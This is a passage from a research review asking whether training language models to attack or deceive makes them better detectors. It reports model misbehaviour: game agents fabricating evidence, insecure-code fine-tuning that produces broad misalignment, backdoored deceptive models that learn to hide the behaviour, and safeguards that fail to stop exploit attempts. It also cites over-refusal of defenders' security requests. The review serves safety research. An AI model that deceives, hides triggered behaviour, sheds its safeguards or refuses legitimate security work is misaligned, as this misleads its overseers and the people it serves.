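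Untrained models won fewer than 20% of games, even at 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning that rewarded winning and completing tasks helped a lot, but it didn't teach the model to identify the impostor. Even when Sarkar and colleagues started this training from a model that had already learned to listen, it soon lost that ability and voted for every player with equal probability. Adding listening to the reinforcement learning raised the win rate greatly, and the speaking reward raised it a little further, to twice the rate for reinforcement learning alone. After several rounds against impostors that were also learning, the crewmates won between 51% and 56% of games.

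The speaking reward added little because the crewmates already spoke usefully without it, often sharing their suspicions. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that learning to listen had indirectly improved the crewmates' speech. This is plausible, since a model with a well-founded suspicion has useful information to share. But the higher win rate also reflects better votes, and the reward for winning could have shaped the messages. A cleaner test would have the trained model speak and only untrained crewmates vote.

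Training improved the crewmates' accusations, which are mostly meant to reveal the truth. But the crewmates often made up evidence to get the right player ejected, so training a model to detect a liar did not make it truthful.

### Trained liars in the detector's seat

Sarkar and colleagues trained their impostors with the speaking reward reversed, so an impostor earned more when its messages drew suspicion away from itself. They don't report having these impostors play as crewmates and asking them who the impostor was, which they could have done with the survey already in the game. That would have directly tested whether learning to lie teaches a model to catch lies.

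Nobody else seems to have trained only the liar and then tested it as a lie detector. *AgentJet* (2026) describes software that can train the werewolves and villagers in the game Werewolf as separate models, which would make the experiment easy, and reports that werewolves are generally easier to train. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned by playing every role in the game. Using the trained model raised the werewolf team's win rate from about 55% to 72%, partly because it had learned to pose as one of the villagers' special roles. Since it practised detecting as well as lying, any improvement as a villager could have come from either kind of practice.

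Rewarding a model only for winning may not be enough for such an experiment. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained one player at a time against fixed opponents in several games, usually rotating it through the roles. Rewards for the final result did not reliably improve its play, even in a short game. It is hard to tell from a single win or loss which of many statements helped, whereas Sarkar and colleagues' speaking reward gives feedback on each message.

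The test also needs to measure detection separately from winning. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game of Werewolf in which the trained villagers repeated their Seer's suspicions word for word and then voted out a werewolf. In a different game that it wasn't trained on, the same model played the Chameleon, who has to blend in with the other players. It copied an honest player's clue and accusation, and the group voted out an innocent person. Repeating what others say can therefore help either the villagers or a liar win, depending on whether the first speaker is right.

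## Misuse and safety costs of training on attacks

A model that has learned to produce attacks can produce them for anyone who gets access to it, and the training may also make it less safe in ways unrelated to those attacks. Most experiments on these harms did not test detection, so they can't show whether the same training also improved it.

### Fine-tuning on descriptions of attacks

CyberLLMInstruct is a public dataset of 54,928 instructions and responses about cyberattacks. About 35% concern malware, and 25% concern phishing and other ways of manipulating people. The responses explain attacks in steps and pseudo-code but contain no working malicious code. In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) trained four open models on this dataset, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then tested the models with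 garak, a program that sends a fixed set of adversarial prompts and records how often a model gives a harmful or inappropriate output.

The table gives these failure rates for prompt injection, a category in which garak includes some jailbreaks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After the original dataset | After a reworded dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.6% | 63.2% | 4.5% |
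| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8% | 71.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 9.5% | 72.0% | 4.2% |

Failures that disclosed sensitive information also rose, from 15–19% to 56–63%. The models still had some use after fine-tuning. In the same group's earlier work with the dataset, fine-tuned models scored up to 92.5% on CyberMetric, a test of security knowledge.

The last column of the table is ElZemity and colleagues' remedy. They had a language model reword every example, keeping the technical content but adding warnings about misuse, a statement of the legal limits and an explanation of how defenders use the information. Models trained on this version failed less often than they had before any fine-tuning. (Finding a model to do the rewording was awkward, because several commercial ones refused to touch the material. ElZemity and colleagues settled on DeepSeek-R1, partly because it has fewer safeguards.)

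Both versions of the dataset cover the same attacks, so knowledge of attacks can't fully explain the loss. How the examples present that knowledge seems to matter more. However, training on responses full of warnings may make a model cautious about everything, and garak's failure rates don't measure whether the model now refuses legitimate questions from security analysts.

Neither garak nor CyberMetric measures detection, and a model that obeys an injected instruction might still label it correctly if asked. But losing resistance to injected instructions is a serious problem if an attack-trained language model is to be used as a detector, because the hostile material it reads can include an instruction to report that nothing is wrong. A model that has become much more likely to follow such instructions could recognise attacks better in a laboratory test and still catch fewer of them in use.

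### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a stranger side effect, which they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models on responses containing code with security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

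Two controls narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so further training on code is not enough to produce the effect. Learning to write vulnerabilities is not enough either, because the effect did not appear when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. The remaining difference is that the harmful examples show an assistant giving people flawed code for no good reason. A plausible explanation is that the models learned something general from this about what sort of assistant they were supposed to be. ElZemity and colleagues' rewording may work for the same reason, since it also supplies a legitimate purpose.

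This makes the result less alarming for the bug-planting systems described earlier. Wei and colleagues' injector, for example, is explicitly instructed to break a program so that a solver can practise repairing it, which is closer to the educational control than to the harmful dataset. But their tests covered only software repair and would not have revealed a change in the model's general behaviour.

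Giving the training data an innocent purpose also does little to prevent misuse. If a model has learned to write vulnerable code whenever a request sounds educational, an adversary only has to say that the code is for a class. The educational framing could prevent broad misbehaviour but still let anyone use the model to write vulnerable code.

Betley and colleagues tested their models on general prompts, which don't measure detection, so their result shows a harm from the training but leaves open whether it also improves detection. Researchers could test this with the same models by giving the insecure-code, secure-code and educational versions the same mixture of vulnerable and repaired functions and asking which functions contain a flaw. The secure-code version would be close to a matched control.

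### Why models lose their safety training

A model's safety training is easy to undo. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on 100 or fewer harmful examples largely removed it from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, although developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training. The fine-tuned models followed almost any harmful instruction, including ones unlike the examples. The CyberLLMInstruct dataset is more than 500 times larger than a 100-example set.

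Harmless data can have a similar effect. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that models became substantially easier to jailbreak when the new data closely resembled the data used for safety training, as measured by the model's internal representations, even when the new data was entirely benign. Security data probably does resemble the dangerous requests that developers use in safety training. But ElZemity and colleagues' reworded dataset presumably does too, and it made models safer, so resemblance alone can't determine the effect on safety.

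The finding also suggests that the CyberLLMInstruct experiment lacks a control. ElZemity and colleagues compared three versions of each model but trained none of them on the same amount of unrelated, harmless text. Some of the damage in the table may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from training on attacks.

Several methods aim to prevent or repair the loss. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found that ordinary fine-tuning shifts the internal features that control refusal, and they restrict training so that these features stay put. In a simplified version with a single refusal direction u (a vector of length 1), suppose fine-tuning would change the model's internal state by Δ. The method would instead allow only

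Δ − (Δ·u)u,

which removes the part of the change that lies along u and keeps the rest. Models trained with RefusalGuard resisted attacks about as well as the original models and stayed competitive at their new tasks.

*LSSF* (2026) describes a way to restore safety to models that have lost it. It finds that the directions associated with safety stay largely the same after fine-tuning, while the model drifts along them, so developers can move it back without much effect on what it has learned. Together, these results suggest that a model can gain a new skill and remain safe.

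Both methods, however, assume that the new skill doesn't conflict with refusing. That is mostly true for a model that answers questions about security. But an attacker such as Self-RedTeam's has to write harmful prompts when asked, which is what refusing prevents. Developers who want a model that can both attack and refuse need it to distinguish authorised requests to attack from unauthorised ones, and this ability is harder to preserve than a general tendency to refuse.

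Some trained-in behaviour also survives attempts to remove it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively only when a particular trigger appeared. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training taught the models to hide it better. The behaviour was deliberately hidden, which makes this a harder case than a model that has merely stopped refusing. But the result means that good scores after a repair are weak evidence that an attack-trained model no longer tends to generate attacks.

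### Kimi K3.1 Pro, with and without security data

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has tried something like the reverse experiment by removing security content from a model's training. In October 2026 it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rising steadily as this further training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Because it planned to publish the weights, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

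Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, describes Moonshot's test of the effect. The tasks use real vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the Exim mail server. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and must write an exploit that runs code of its choosing in an isolated environment. It gets up to three attempts and has no strict time limit.

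A version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal of hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that Kimi K3 had scored 33.3% and a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 85.7%. The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points).

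The three attempts may hide part of the effect. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt would solve a share

1 − (1 − p)³

of the tasks. The scores would then correspond to a p of 54% without the removal, 43% with it, and 13% for K3. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a drop from 54% to 43% would matter more to an attacker with one chance than the headline scores suggest.

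Even so, K3.1 Pro kept most of the skill, probably in part because writing an exploit takes the same abilities as other difficult programming. K3.1 Pro also started from K3's weights, so removing data from the later training could not erase what K3 had already learned.

The effect on defence matters most here, but it is unknown. Coverage of the launch gives no scores from before and after the removal for a defensive task, such as reviewing a change to a program or telling malware from ordinary files. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. That suggests the removal did little harm to general coding, but the score is only for the released version.

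Moonshot could answer the question by having the filtered and unfiltered versions review the same vulnerable and repaired code at a fixed false positive rate. Outside researchers can't, because only the filtered version is public. A drop in the filtered model's defensive score would still be hard to interpret, because Moonshot removed security-related data in general, including material on finding vulnerabilities, which defenders also learn from. An experiment to isolate the effect of attack training would remove only the tasks that reward a working exploit.

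It is also unclear how long the reduction will last once people can retrain the weights. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with its open model gpt-oss, and before publishing it, tried to make the model more dangerous itself. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of cyber risk, and this contributed to the decision to publish. Applying the same procedure to K3.1 Pro would show how easily someone could recover the missing 9.5 points.

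### Restricting access to attack-capable models

If training can't easily separate dangerous skills from useful ones, developers can control who uses the model. The strictest option is to keep it in-house, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. Anthropic took a less strict approach with a general-purpose model in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two products built on the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

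OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a similar trusted-access programme and acknowledges that the company is still working out which capabilities to offer broadly. Comparing Fable with Mythos as detectors would be useful to customers, but it would measure how much the safeguards hinder defenders. It could not measure the effect of attack training, because both share the same underlying model.

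Some developers delay a release instead. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August because its tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a finding that requires stronger safeguards under the company's own rules. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because of cybersecurity risk.

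These restrictions hinder defenders, because a request to analyse a vulnerability looks much the same whoever sends it. 0dev's *Kimi K3 Fixes Security Bugs Refused by Other AI Models*, a short anonymous post, reports that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Fable refused to analyse some code because of their cyber safeguards, and that Kimi K3 fixed the bugs. It adds that the AI company Hugging Face had similar trouble while responding to a security incident. One post is weak evidence of how often this happens, but safeguards that block defenders will push some of them towards models without such safeguards.

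The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that open-weight models lag the best closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Open-weight models' safeguards may also do little to prevent misuse. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, and CAISI reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

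An article in Lawfare goes further and agrees with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that nobody can now confine these capabilities to well-meaning users. Zellers similarly argued for releasing Grover because others would soon build an equivalent anyway. This reasoning works better against permanent secrecy than against delay, because a few months is enough to find and repair many flaws. A developer can also loosen access later but can't recall published weights.

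The estimated lag of open models behind the frontier is a lag in offensive ability. AISI tests models on narrow cyber tasks and on simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack. These tests don't measure the lag in detecting attacks, which could be smaller or larger.

### Do defenders need offensive skill?

Starace and colleagues make the strongest claim for building attackers, arguing that researchers who have never built a deceptive system cannot develop methods for detecting one, just as nobody could develop antiviral drugs without studying viruses. They add that restricting this research would achieve little, because capable models learn to deceive without anyone training them to.

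"Cannot" is too strong, because Anthropic built its jailbreak classifiers without training an attacker, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's probes detected a model's deception in Among Us after learning from examples of dishonesty outside the game. The virus comparison supports only data transfer. Virologists need samples of a virus to detect it, but that doesn't suggest that a system trained to attack would itself be a good detector.

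A narrower version of the claim has better evidence. Software defenders need working exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. Lbath and colleagues used exploits to check the vulnerabilities they had planted, and discarded most of them. Wallace and colleagues' GPT-Red results support a similar conclusion about prompt injection, because prompts from a trained attacker hardened a defender more than prompts from an untrained one.

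Developers also argue that general capability helps defenders. Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand* says that the same abilities that make AI dangerous in the wrong hands let it find and fix flaws. OpenAI's example is Aardvark, an agent that scans code, proposes repairs and has found previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. Moonshot makes a related argument for publishing weights, saying in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

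These companies are describing their own products, but their claim that offensive and defensive skills overlap is plausible, and the small effect of Moonshot's data removal is consistent with it. The overlap doesn't establish that practising attacks improves defence. If general coding ability drives both, a developer could improve defence by training a model on coding and repair, without rewarding attacks. The model would still gain some offensive skill as a side effect.

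There is only limited direct evidence that offensive practice is unnecessary. When Wei and colleagues trained a model only to plant bugs, it got worse at repairing them. CyberDual compared only three reviewers, and the best of them was the weakest attacker. In Among Us, deception ratings rose without a matching rise in detection ratings. None of these results rules out a benefit from a better-designed programme.

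Timing gives attackers a further advantage. A defender who learns of a flaw has to write and test a fix, then get it installed on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that is still vulnerable. The Lawfare article notes that AI is shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited. A skill that helped both sides find flaws equally well could therefore still leave defenders worse off, at least until they automate writing, testing and installing fixes.

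Starace and colleagues propose rules, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, for developers who train attackers. They rate each project on five scales, including how severe, widespread and reversible the possible harm is, and the worst score sets the project's level from 1 to 4. At level 3 and above, researchers must develop detection and mitigation alongside any deceptive ability. At level 4, which covers mechanisms designed to evade detection, they must also notify regulators, undergo outside security audits and limit publication.

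Co-training would often satisfy the level 3 rule automatically, since it produces a detector or defender along with the attacker. But the definition of level 4 may be too broad. Read literally, it covers RADAR's paraphraser, which learned to make machine-written text pass as human, and few people would want to restrict that as tightly as research on the most dangerous pathogens.

Limits on publication would have to cover data as well as model weights. Even if a developer keeps the attacking model private, other researchers will want the attacks it generated, to check the results or train their own detectors. The CyberLLMInstruct dataset is freely available, and fine-tuning on it weakened the safety of all four models that ElZemity and colleagues tested, even though the dataset contains no working malicious code.
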